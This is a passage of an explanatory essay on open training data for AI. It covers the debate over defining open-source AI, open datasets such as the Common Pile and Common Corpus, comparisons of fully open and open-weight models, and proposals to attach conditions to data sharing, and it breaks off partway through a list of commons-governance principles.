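# Open Data for AI and the Security Case Against Unrestricted Release

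## What can be open in an AI system

An AI model learns from training data, which can be text, images, measurements or other records. What it learns is stored in its weights, a file of numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Many developers keep the data and weights private and offer the model only through a website or an online service, which makes it a closed model. Others let anyone download the weights, which makes it an open-weight model whether or not they publish anything else. A handful publish the weights, the code and the training data, which makes their models fully open.

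People disagree about how much of this material should be public. Some want training data that anyone can obtain, inspect and reuse, and often models that anyone can download. Others warn that releasing some datasets and models would help attackers or hostile states. "Open data agenda" is a loose label for what the first group wants done about data. It has no founding document, and its supporters disagree about how far it should go. The word "open" is also ambiguous, because a developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold the rest.

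### From raw data to a released model

Few developers describe the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does so for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) begins with collection. Web pages make up the largest share of the text, and the team added computer code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and academic papers. For the papers, the team ran its own crawler, a program that visits sites and copies what it finds. The crawler identified itself to each site, obeyed the owners' instructions on what to leave alone and did not bypass paywalls. It collected 238 million PDF files.

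The team then discarded more than half of them. It first removed spam, non-English documents and files that would not convert cleanly to text, which left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million. Two small AI models next looked for personal information and sorted documents by type, so that the team could remove a bank statement but keep a conference paper listing its authors' employers. That left 148 million. Final rules, such as one excluding documents in which tables took up more than 30% of the text, reduced the total to 108 million. Data filtering means removing chosen material so that the model does not learn it. The aim here was mostly quality and privacy, but a developer can filter for other reasons, including safety.

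The sources totaled more than 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the team had to decide how much of each to use. They trained many tiny models on different blends, tested each one on a set of tasks, and used the results to predict the best blend of about 6 trillion tokens. The best web pages appear in that blend up to seven times.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, processed 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Two shorter stages followed, the first heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, and the second on long documents. Some of the text in the first of these shorter stages came from other companies'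 models, including worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

Training up to this point produces a base model, which continues a text well but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on much smaller datasets, changes how the model behaves. Ai2 fine-tuned its model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards good attempts. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method.

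Finally, the developer decides separately whether to release each part. Ai2, for example, published the final weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), the exact training data, the larger pool from which it drew that data, the code and the training logs.

### What each part allows

Weights are the most immediately useful part. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that releasing them lets people adapt the model in ways its developer never planned and run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send its records to anyone. ("Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends.) It also means the developer can no longer see what users do. Adapting a model takes far less computing than building one. The newsletter aicentral, in *What "Open-Weight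 AI" Means*, estimates that fine-tuning for a specialised task takes hours on a single high-end processor. But someone who has only the weights cannot find out which sources the model learned from, audit them for bias, work out the copyright position or rebuild the model independently.

Open training data lets outsiders examine a model's sources. They can check whether the data includes a particular book or exam question, measure how much of it is in Swahili, or remove a category of documents and train a new model on the rest. They also need the weights to study what the original model learned from the data, and the code to be sure how the developer cleaned, weighted and ordered it.

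Training code records those steps exactly, and other people can run it on their own data. Without the original data or the weights, though, they cannot reproduce or run the developer's model. Documentation is the easiest part to publish and the only one that developers of closed models commonly provide. It includes model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results, and data sheets, which describe how a dataset was made. Readers cannot check a data sheet unless they can also see the data.

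Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Qwen 3 32B are the same size, but only Olmo is fully open. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is open-weight. Anyone can download it, but Alibaba has released neither the base model nor the pre-training data. The two are close in Ai2's tests. Olmo scored 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Qwen scored 67.3 to Olmo's 57.5 on a set of hard science questions. A company that wants a chatbot on its own servers could use either and might never notice that Qwen came without its pre-training data.

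Access to training data and checkpoints helps researchers work out why a model behaves as it does. Ettinger and colleagues show why the data matters with the example of reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models. If the test questions were already in the undisclosed training data, meaningless rewards can raise a model's score as much as correct ones do, so an outsider who sees the score rise cannot tell whether the method works. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows the use of checkpoints. It studies how later training changes the way six base models use what they know. For three models from the Olmo and Apertus families (Apertus is a Swiss public project), the developers had released a checkpoint after every stage, so the researchers could follow the change step by step. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the study compares only the start and the end of that training.

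Fully open models remain scarce. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable releases for a September 2026 report and found none with a complete account of its data, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Announcements can also differ from what is available to download. That same month, CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* described six models from the research institute IFM, the largest with 375 billion weights. But on its download page for the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, IFM provided the final weights and said the data and training code would come later.

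### Open data and the Open Source AI Definition

Data had an agreed standard of openness before AI did. Under Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*, data is open if anyone can freely access, use, modify and share it for any purpose, subject at most to conditions that preserve its provenance and openness, such as naming the source. The *Open Data Handbook* splits this into a legal test and a technical one. The licence has to permit reuse, and the data has to be available in bulk, in machine-readable form, for no more than the cost of copying it. Much training data would fail the legal test even when anyone can download it, because web crawls collect work whose owners never permitted reuse.

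That gap between what people can obtain and what they may lawfully pass on underlies the main dispute over definitions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and must supply what people need to modify it: the weights, the full code for processing data and training, and "Data Information". Data Information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover the origin, selection, labelling and filtering of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must also list all the data that is publicly available or on sale, and where to get it.

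The developer must therefore describe all the data but need not release all of it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains how this works for four classes of data. Developers must share data that is legally open. They must say where to find data that is public but not legally open, and where to get data that others can obtain, including for a fee. They must describe data they cannot share, such as a hospital's patient records, in enough detail for another hospital to assemble an equivalent set from its own patients.

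OSI's reasons are partly practical. Laws that allow training on data often forbid sharing it, and work that is in the public domain in one country may not be in another. OSI believes that requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. It also rejects the analogy between training data and source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source, but people who adapt a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. During drafting, OSI decided to treat training data as "a benefit, not a requirement" (*Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*).

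Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thinks this defeats the purpose of an open source definition, because the public cannot reproduce a system whose training set stays hidden (*Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, 2024). Kühn also blames the drafting process, saying that OSI had decided a definition was not worth publishing if no existing system could meet it, which favoured companies with systems already on the market. Kühn's ideal is freely licensed, public training sets, but Kühn is unsure whether anything short of that can respect users' rights and expects the question to take at least a decade to answer. Kühn called on OSI to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations.

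The materials needed to modify a model depend on the kind of modification. The weights and code are enough for fine-tuning. A researcher who wants to remove a set of documents and see what changes needs the documents themselves, not just a description of them. Building a "substantially equivalent" system from a description also cannot verify that the description was true. However, fully rebuilding even a mid-sized model costs millions of dollars, so few people could exercise the right to do so if they had it.

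Governments have since leaned towards the stricter reading. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding set of labels, which OSI helped to draft:

| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a full description of the missing part | Open source |
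| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts some uses |

People commonly use "open-weight" for both of the last two rows. Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged that, for the second row, the ministers allow fewer exceptions than its own definition does. The definition may still change, since OSI began a two-year fellowship in June 2026 to study what should be called open source and to build agreement on it.

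### From government data to training data

Open data and AI were linked before the current debate over security. Davies (2019), in *Algorithms and AI*, traces several pioneers of open government data to AI research. In the 2000s they wanted public bodies to publish structured records that software could connect, and a British project of that kind helped lead to the government's data portal, data.gov.uk. The AI systems that revived commercial interest after 2012 instead learned from labelled images, and the biggest companies trained theirs on data from their own customers.

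Policymakers linked open data and AI again in October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended an "Open Data for AI" initiative, in which the US government would release a significant number of datasets to speed up research and encourage universities and companies to use open data standards. The Royal Society made a similar case in Britain in 2017. Comparable proposals appeared for India and for African countries, and in the AI strategies that Uruguay and Argentina were drawing up. Davies found that the open data movement itself was slow to take an interest.

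In all these plans, the state published its records for others to use in building models. With large language models, the data that mattered was held by the developers, who trained on text from across the public web. Some grew more secretive as they did so. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, notes that OpenAI let anyone download GPT-2 in 2019 but offered its successor, GPT-3, only through a service it controlled. Campaigners now also wanted AI companies to disclose what they had trained on, but this was difficult because much of that material belonged to other people. Tarkowski proposes moving beyond open data towards data commons, which are shared datasets governed by rules that contributors or a trusted steward set.

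### What publication changes

A developer can withdraw a closed model, forcing its users to move to another, but cannot recall weights once they have been released. NTIA points out that a hosting site can delete the files, but anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could shut it off. Released datasets cannot be recalled either, and open data is also legally irrevocable, because the Open Definition requires a licence to "irrevocably permit" use, modification and redistribution. A cautious developer can therefore start with a closed system and open it in stages.

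Data and weights also carry different risks. To misuse weights, someone needs hardware to run them and perhaps some fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, and can then give the altered copy to others. Turning a dataset into a model requires training, and Ai2 needed about a thousand processors for eight weeks to train on its trillions of tokens. But people can read a dataset directly, and it holds names, addresses or laboratory measurements in full, whereas weights keep what Kühn likens to a heavily compressed copy. Developers can also use the same dataset years later to train other models with better methods. If the dataset is small and specialised, a few hours of fine-tuning may be enough to add its contents to an open-weight model that somebody else has already paid to build.

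## What advocates of open data for AI ask for, and why

Separate groups have published programmes for open data, and these overlap enough to form a common list of demands. The fullest programme is *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI*, a brief that Odrozek, Mishra and colleagues (2025) wrote for the G7 governments. It draws on the experience of 30 builders of open datasets, whom Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, brought together.

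### The common list

Odrozek and colleagues begin with material that the public has already paid for. Much of the text held by governments, libraries and research institutes is hard to reuse because it sits on paper, behind restrictive access rules or in badly documented files. Odrozek and colleagues want the G7 to mandate and fund large-scale digitisation of public-domain works and government records, in formats that software can read. Institutions that open their collections would get grants, tax incentives or partnerships with companies. The proposals also include public money for free tools that extract text from awkward formats such as PDFs.

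Published government data can still be hard for AI developers to collect. Many of them take their text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Computer Weekly's *2026 is the year we must get serious* (2026) reports a 2025 study by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, which found that Common Crawl cannot reliably reach large volumes of the data that the UK government publishes. The article gives no percentage, so the size of the gap is unclear. The worry is that a chatbot trained without the official page on a welfare benefit will give people incomplete or misleading advice. Another study found that many local councils publish data in formats designed for reports, with inconsistent layouts, little metadata and no interface through which software could request the data.

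Metadata here means the record of where a document came from and what its owner allows. Volunteers who assemble datasets often cannot find this information, and many cannot afford a lawyer. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why nobody had yet trained a sizeable model on open text alone: unreliable metadata, the cost of digitising paper documents, and the range of legal and technical skills required. Odrozek and colleagues propose a common standard for recording each item's source, legal status and permissions. They also propose a "safe harbour", which would let someone who had included a document by mistake correct the error before facing legal liability.

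Finally, advocates want datasets to be maintained. A free dataset earns nothing, so its maintainers depend on short-term grants and unpaid work. Odrozek and colleagues want governments to fund widely used datasets as infrastructure and to create public repositories with clear rules. They suggest that companies contribute too, perhaps through a model like Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges commercial users for structured access to Wikipedia's content while everyone else uses it free. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that keeps a register of open software, data and content, asks for a reusable toolkit that any country could adapt to collect and prepare its own training data.

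### Where the programmes differ

The groups disagree about how open data must be to count as open. Creative Commons, which maintains the best-known open licences, takes a strict line in *Why Digital Public Goods, including AI, Should Depend on Open Data*. It accepts that some data should stay private, but says developers who hold such data should describe it in detail and call it closed. The Digital Public Goods Alliance applies a similar rule to datasets, requiring the whole collection to carry an open licence and be available from one address. It allows logins and registration if they do not discriminate between users.

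The choice of definition can determine whether a model counts as open source. A German project trained Soofi S, a German and English language model, mostly on open data, plus one newspaper and business archive that it licensed commercially. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) argues that the model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition because its developers account for every source. The model would fail stricter European proposals under which anyone must be able to redistribute every token.

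The standard for digital public goods is strict, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as meeting it. In a foreword to the study, Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring fully open data and weights may create risks of misuse. Creative Commons would ease the problem by recognising the open parts of a system separately.

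*Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes three levels of openness: access for authorised users only, access for anyone on equal terms but possibly for a fee, and fully open data. The OECD says governments should make data "as open as possible" and "as closed as necessary", and names national security among the reasons for closing it. It applies the same principle to some AI models, reasoning that they encode their training data. The British government announced £100 million for a National Data Library in June 2025, but Computer Weekly reported early the next year that the government had not decided whether some users would have to pay.

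None of these groups wants everything published. Odrozek and colleagues give as examples of exceptions maps of energy grids and transport networks, which could expose weaknesses to attackers, and Indigenous cultural material, which outsiders could exploit. Advocates of open data and people worried about security agree that there should be exceptions, but they disagree about how many there should be and who should decide.

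### Four arguments for open training data

Advocates first argue that open data lowers the cost of building a model. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) note in *Common Corpus* that gathering and cleaning text has become one of the main costs of training a language model. Once someone publishes a clean dataset, other teams can download it at little cost. If both premises hold, open datasets let universities, small companies and public bodies build models they could not otherwise afford. One small example is *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish model with only 151 million weights, whose developers took most of their text from public collections, including web pages, an encyclopaedia and folk poems. The Soofi S team took much of its web text, code and mathematics from datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia had released.

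The scientific argument for open data is that researchers who study how training data shapes a model need the data itself, and other laboratories need it to repeat their work, so it has to be public and stay public. EleutherAI's Pythia, a family of 16 models from 2023, is the standard example. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints along the way, so researchers can study cause and effect in training. Open weights alone allow some repeatability, since a social scientist can keep a frozen copy of a model and rerun an analysis years later.

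Data published without permission may not stay public. Langlais and colleagues report that Books3, a large collection of books, and MATH, a popular set of test problems, were taken down over copyright complaints. They also cite LAION, an image dataset that its maintainers withdrew after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and later reissued without the suspect images. Private copies of such datasets may survive, but other laboratories cannot openly obtain them to check earlier results.

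Advocates argue that open data can help languages that companies neglect. A model learns a language mainly from text in that language, and companies have little commercial reason to collect text for a small or poor market. Public archives often hold such text, and if governments open them, someone can build models that the market would not supply. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend paying for local-language data as public infrastructure. Scraping the web is a poor substitute. Langlais and colleagues cite an audit of multilingual datasets in which many contained less than 50% usable text and 15 sources contained none.

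The fourth argument is legal. According to Baack and colleagues, at the start of 2025 the EU and Japan allowed developers to train on copyrighted work without permission under certain restrictions, while US law was unclear. Developers often cited the threat of lawsuits as a reason to say less about their data. Website owners were also increasingly restricting crawling. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted it for 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text. But authors who choose an open licence have already given permission, and work in the public domain doesn't require it. A developer who trained only on such text could therefore publish all of it.

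This last argument works only if there is enough openly licensed text, of good enough quality, to train a useful model. Two groups have tried to find out whether there is.

### The Common Pile

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted only work that was in the public domain or under a licence that meets the Open Definition, such as CC BY, which requires naming the author. They rejected work under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The sources include scientific papers, US patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, computer code and a software community's chat logs.

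Much of the work was checking licences. People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering" and, to avoid it, left out whole sources whose labels they did not trust. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a marker may cover only one photograph on a page. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own speech under an open licence and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They also excluded text written by other AI models, since no one has established who can license it.

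Filtering then cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes. Code shrank the most, from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26, because the team kept only well-documented files in common programming languages. They trained small models on individual sources to see which were most useful, and used the results to set the blend. Scientific papers from one collection make up 27% of the blend, while patents, by far the largest source after filtering, make up 4%.

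The team compared eight datasets or variants by training the same 1.7-billion-weight model on 28 billion tokens from each. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on their open blend averaged 40.8, while models trained on three earlier open collections scored between 36.2 and 37.6. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered crawl of mostly unlicensed pages, scored 43.7. The open-blend model matched it on science and school subjects but scored lower on everyday situations, probably because personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages rarely carry an open licence.

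The team next trained two full models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with models of about the same size. MMLU tests academic knowledge, HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T (open text) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
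| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| Comma 2T (open text) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Models trained on openly licensed text performed about as well as models of the same size that were trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. This contradicts the claim that a competent model needs copyrighted books and newspapers. But the models trained on unlicensed text date from 2023 and early 2024, and Qwen3, a 2025 model, performs far better than all of them.

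The Common Pile has too little text to easily support a training run like Qwen3's. The filtered collection is 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the ratio of bytes to tokens in the team's own blend. Qwen3 8B trained on nearly 80 times as many. To train one model on 1 trillion tokens, the team repeated many sources six times. To train a second on 2 trillion, they ran through the same blend twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources, and they suspect the repetition limited that model's performance. However, the supply is growing, with about half of the raw collection dating from 2020 or later.

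An open licence still leaves some legal and ethical doubts. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an author who chose one years ago may not have anticipated AI training. CC BY also requires credit, which a dataset can easily give by listing its authors, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the people whose writing shaped it.

### Common Corpus and the text that crawlers miss

The French company PleIAs aimed for breadth with Common Corpus, which holds just under 2 trillion tokens, most of them in the public domain and the rest under open licences. Langlais and colleagues divide it into six collections covering government, culture, science, code, the open web and structured facts from Wikidata. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each, whereas the Common Pile is mostly English.

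The scanned text of old books and newspapers is full of misread letters, so the team trained one model to detect these errors and another to correct them. The second model sometimes has to rewrite badly damaged passages, so part of the historical text is a model's reconstruction. Another model flags toxic passages, which are common in newspapers more than 80 years old. The team also replaced phone numbers and email addresses with invented ones, so that models would still learn what they look like.

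PleIAs found most of the scientific papers in Common Corpus through OpenAlex, a public catalogue, and trusted the licences listed there. Kandpal and colleagues refused to use OpenAlex because they consider its licence information inaccurate. Common Corpus is larger than their collection partly because PleIAs required less proof that papers were openly licensed. If Kandpal and colleagues are right about OpenAlex, Common Corpus contains some papers that nobody had permission to share.

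PleIAs trained two small models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion weights. On a grammar test covering many languages, the larger one scored 0.797, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799 and well above Ai2's Olmo 1B at 0.699. On two tests of reasoning about everyday events, it scored 0.526 and 0.541, against Gemma's 0.594 and 0.593. Both reasoning tests offer two choices per question, so guessing would score about 0.5, which the PleIAs models barely beat. The results show that the corpus teaches grammar well, but they are weak evidence about reasoning, which models this small often lack whatever their data. Langlais and colleagues describe the corpus as large enough only for small models.

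Langlais and colleagues also think that far more open text exists than anyone has gathered. When they compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, under 2% of the pages overlapped. Libraries keep their scans in databases that crawlers do not enter, and crawlers that find a scientific paper often save the web page with its abstract and miss the PDF. Major sources of open content are therefore hard to find online, which they call the "open data paradox". The ODI's finding about British government data is consistent with this. This suggests that the demands for digitisation and better formats are well aimed, since money spent there would add text that developers do not already have, although nobody has measured how much.

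### Olmo, Apertus and the leading models

The most capable fully open models use a looser standard for data. Olmo 3 and the first version of Switzerland's Apertus share the top score, 89 out of 100, on the *Openness Index*, a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But the licence on Dolma, Ai2's family of training datasets, covers only the collection as a whole, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that such a licence leaves the copyright in each document with its author. Olmo is therefore good evidence that a developer can publish everything and still build a strong model, but it does little to show that openly licensed text is enough to build one.

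Apertus takes a middle position on permission. Its developers trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the data rules for the new version, which was released in October. The developers exclude restrictively licensed material. If a website's owner now opts out of AI crawling, they also remove its pages from crawls made before the opt-out. This respects owners who object, but the Common Pile is stricter because it requires the owner's permission.

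Apertus 1.5 has 70 billion weights but trails recent open-weight models less than half its size. Xu and colleagues ran all the models below with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off. K2-V2 is an earlier model from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B (fully open) | Olmo 3.1 32B (fully open) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
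| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |

The fully open models also differ widely from one another. With thinking on, Olmo 3.1 32B scored 78.8 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while the larger Apertus scored 21.7. Both teams publish their data, so openness cannot explain the gap. They chose different data and training methods, and Ai2 put much more effort into mathematical reasoning.

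Apertus does better on multilingual tests, and its developers made languages a priority. Its 8-billion-weight version scored 59.4 on the multilingual knowledge test, against 46.4 for Olmo 3 7B. It also beat every model in its class, including Qwen3.5 9B, at following instructions over several turns in different languages. But Qwen scored 74.6 on the knowledge test with data that its developer keeps private. So open data can serve neglected languages if someone chooses to use it for them, but a company with undisclosed data may serve some of them better.

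None of the models in the table is close to the frontier. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weight model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 on its general index and the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 60. Mozilla's September report gives the same two scores and adds that the leading open model scored 22 a year earlier, according to Tech.eu. The leading open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are released without their training data, so their rapid progress is not evidence of whether open data works. Fully open models are behind them, a gap that Xu and colleagues acknowledge and say Apertus exists to close.

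### Is computing power the real constraint?

A sceptic could grant all of this and still think that the advocates are asking for the wrong thing. Anyone can already download trillions of tokens of web text. Few can afford the processors to train on them. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For Comma 1T, that gives about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. For Qwen3 8B, it gives about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$, some 40 times as many. On this view, Qwen3 is better because Alibaba could pay for the longer run, and publishing more datasets would mostly help people who already own the machines. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a related point in a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues: an AI system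 can carry an open licence and remain out of reach for people who lack the computing power and expertise to run it.

The comparison with Qwen3 does not separate the effect of data from that of computing power, though, because a run of 36 trillion tokens needs both. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled Comma's training, they had enough computing power but ran short of fresh text. Their experiment with small models shows more clearly that data matters when computing power is fixed. Every model had the same design and the same number of tokens, and changing only the dataset moved the average score from 36.2 to 43.7.

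The cost also depends on the model being trained. PleIAs used 23,040 processor-hours for its larger model. At the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, that is about $46,000, which a university department could afford. Olmo 3 cost millions. The American start-up Arcee trained a competitive open-weight model in 33 days, but had to risk much of its remaining cash to do so, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Published methods can also lower the cost. Ai2 says it trained its smaller Olmo 3 base model 2.5 times as efficiently as Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, measured in processor-hours per token, as The Decoder reported in *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*.

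The objection is therefore strong against anyone who expects open data alone to produce rivals to the leading models, but much weaker against the claim that open data helps people build small, specialised or local-language models, or study how models learn. It is also a reason to ask for public computing power as well as data, as several advocates have done. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a public scheme for sharing computing power. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed a combined $152 million to fully open models for science, according to *NSF OMAI*, Ai2's description of the project it is building with the award.

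Europe is buying far more processors than the roughly 1,000 on which Ai2 trained Olmo 3. Tarkowski, in *A data pathway to building public AI*, counts 13 "AI Factories", which are public computing centres with an average of 25,000 processors each. But Tarkowski doubts that the machines will achieve much without a purpose, and notes that the centres still depend on Nvidia's chips and on proprietary software. Tarkowski also thinks that data is not enough by itself, and wants Europe to direct both data and processors towards one state-of-the-art open model that smaller projects could adapt. Tarkowski expects that, without a public model, shared data will mainly benefit the large companies that can already train on it.

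## Open data with conditions on who may use it and for what

Others besides Tarkowski expect large companies to gain most from shared data. Some people who favour sharing therefore want those who supply the data, or a steward acting for them, to decide who may use it and for what. This departs from the Open Definition, under which data is open only if anyone may use it for any purpose.

### Why some supporters of sharing want conditions

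The Governance Lab (GovLab), a research centre at New York University, held two workshops with 19 senior practitioners in 2025 and 2026. Some worked for governments, including Taiwan's and Brazil's, and others for the World Bank, the OECD, Creative Commons, Microsoft and the AI platform Hugging Face. The organisers asked how data sharing was changing, then had the group discuss the causes and test each claim against their own experience. Zable and Verhulst (2026) coded the notes and, in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, reported the seven themes that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution. The first is that open data is "under strain".

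The study is good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but it cannot show how common those problems are. GovLab chose the participants, who are not a representative sample. Zable and Verhulst acknowledge that such groups tend to defer to senior members and settle on topical concerns.

The main worry was that publishers can no longer see what happens to their data. Open-data policies assumed that an institution would know roughly who was reusing its records and why. Once a company has trained a model on those records, the institution can hardly trace the use, let alone contest it. Participants said that people who had shared data for research or public service were seeing it go into commercial products with little return, and that some might start to withhold it. Publishers also pay for the extra bandwidth when AI companies' bots copy their sites.

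Other critics worry more about harm than money. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine psychiatric patients who volunteer voice recordings so that a hospital can train a model to detect mental illness. An insurer could later obtain the model, or the anonymised recordings, and use them to screen people who phone its hotline. EU data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so little would prevent the transfer. The law does cover the screening, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. The patients agreed to help psychiatry, and the people harmed may never have been patients. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a real precedent in UK Biobank, a British store of medical data that shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

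### The complaint of extraction

Poorer countries often complain about who owns the products built from their data. GovLab's participants described fears of "digital colonialism", in which foreign companies collect a country's languages, public records and community knowledge, build AI services from them and sell those services back. Millennium Post's *AI Summit* reported that Shashi Tharoor, an Indian MP, made a similar argument at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. He praised open data, citing American weather records, whose free release gave rise to whole industries. But he argued that if openness runs only one way, some countries supply raw data while others take the profits. He wants governments to ask "why is this data being released, for whom, and under what safeguards".

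The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* makes a proposal in response to this complaint. It would attach duties to large-scale use of Indians' personal data, and it rejects strict localisation, which would keep the data inside the country. A company training a general-purpose model on such data would keep a copy of the relevant datasets in India, so that regulators could trace what it had used and, if necessary, order it to delete data or retrain the model. Companies that earn a lot from Indian data would also have to contribute in return, and could choose to train models for local needs, fund Indian research, give data or computing power to public data trusts, or support laboratories and courses. Start-ups and research institutions would face lighter rules. The government would enforce these duties mainly by making compliance a condition of access to its own datasets and contracts.

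In a separate proposal in December 2025, an Indian government committee suggested a blanket licence that would let developers train on copyrighted work and pay royalties only when they launch a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). A university that trained a model purely for research would presumably owe no royalties.

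A foreign company that copies a dataset leaves the original in place, and an Indian start-up can still use it, so the word "extraction" can mislead. The loss comes from unequal ability to exploit the data and from what people later pay for the resulting services. Restricting access does not fix the unequal ability. GovLab's participants stressed that countries also need skills, infrastructure and enforceable rules. India's menu of contributions tries to build some of that ability, so it addresses the problem better than a ban on exports would.

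### Four ways to attach conditions

**A governed data commons** lets a community decide who may use the data and for what. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom distinguished open access, where nobody limits use, from a commons, where a defined group makes the rules. Copying a dataset does not deplete it the way fishing depletes a stock, but somebody has to keep cleaning, documenting and hosting it, and users can benefit from that work without contributing.

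Ostrom found eight features that lasting commons tend to share. For a dataset, they amount roughly to the following procedure:

1. The members define what the collection contains and who belongs to the group.
2. They match what users may take to what users must contribute.
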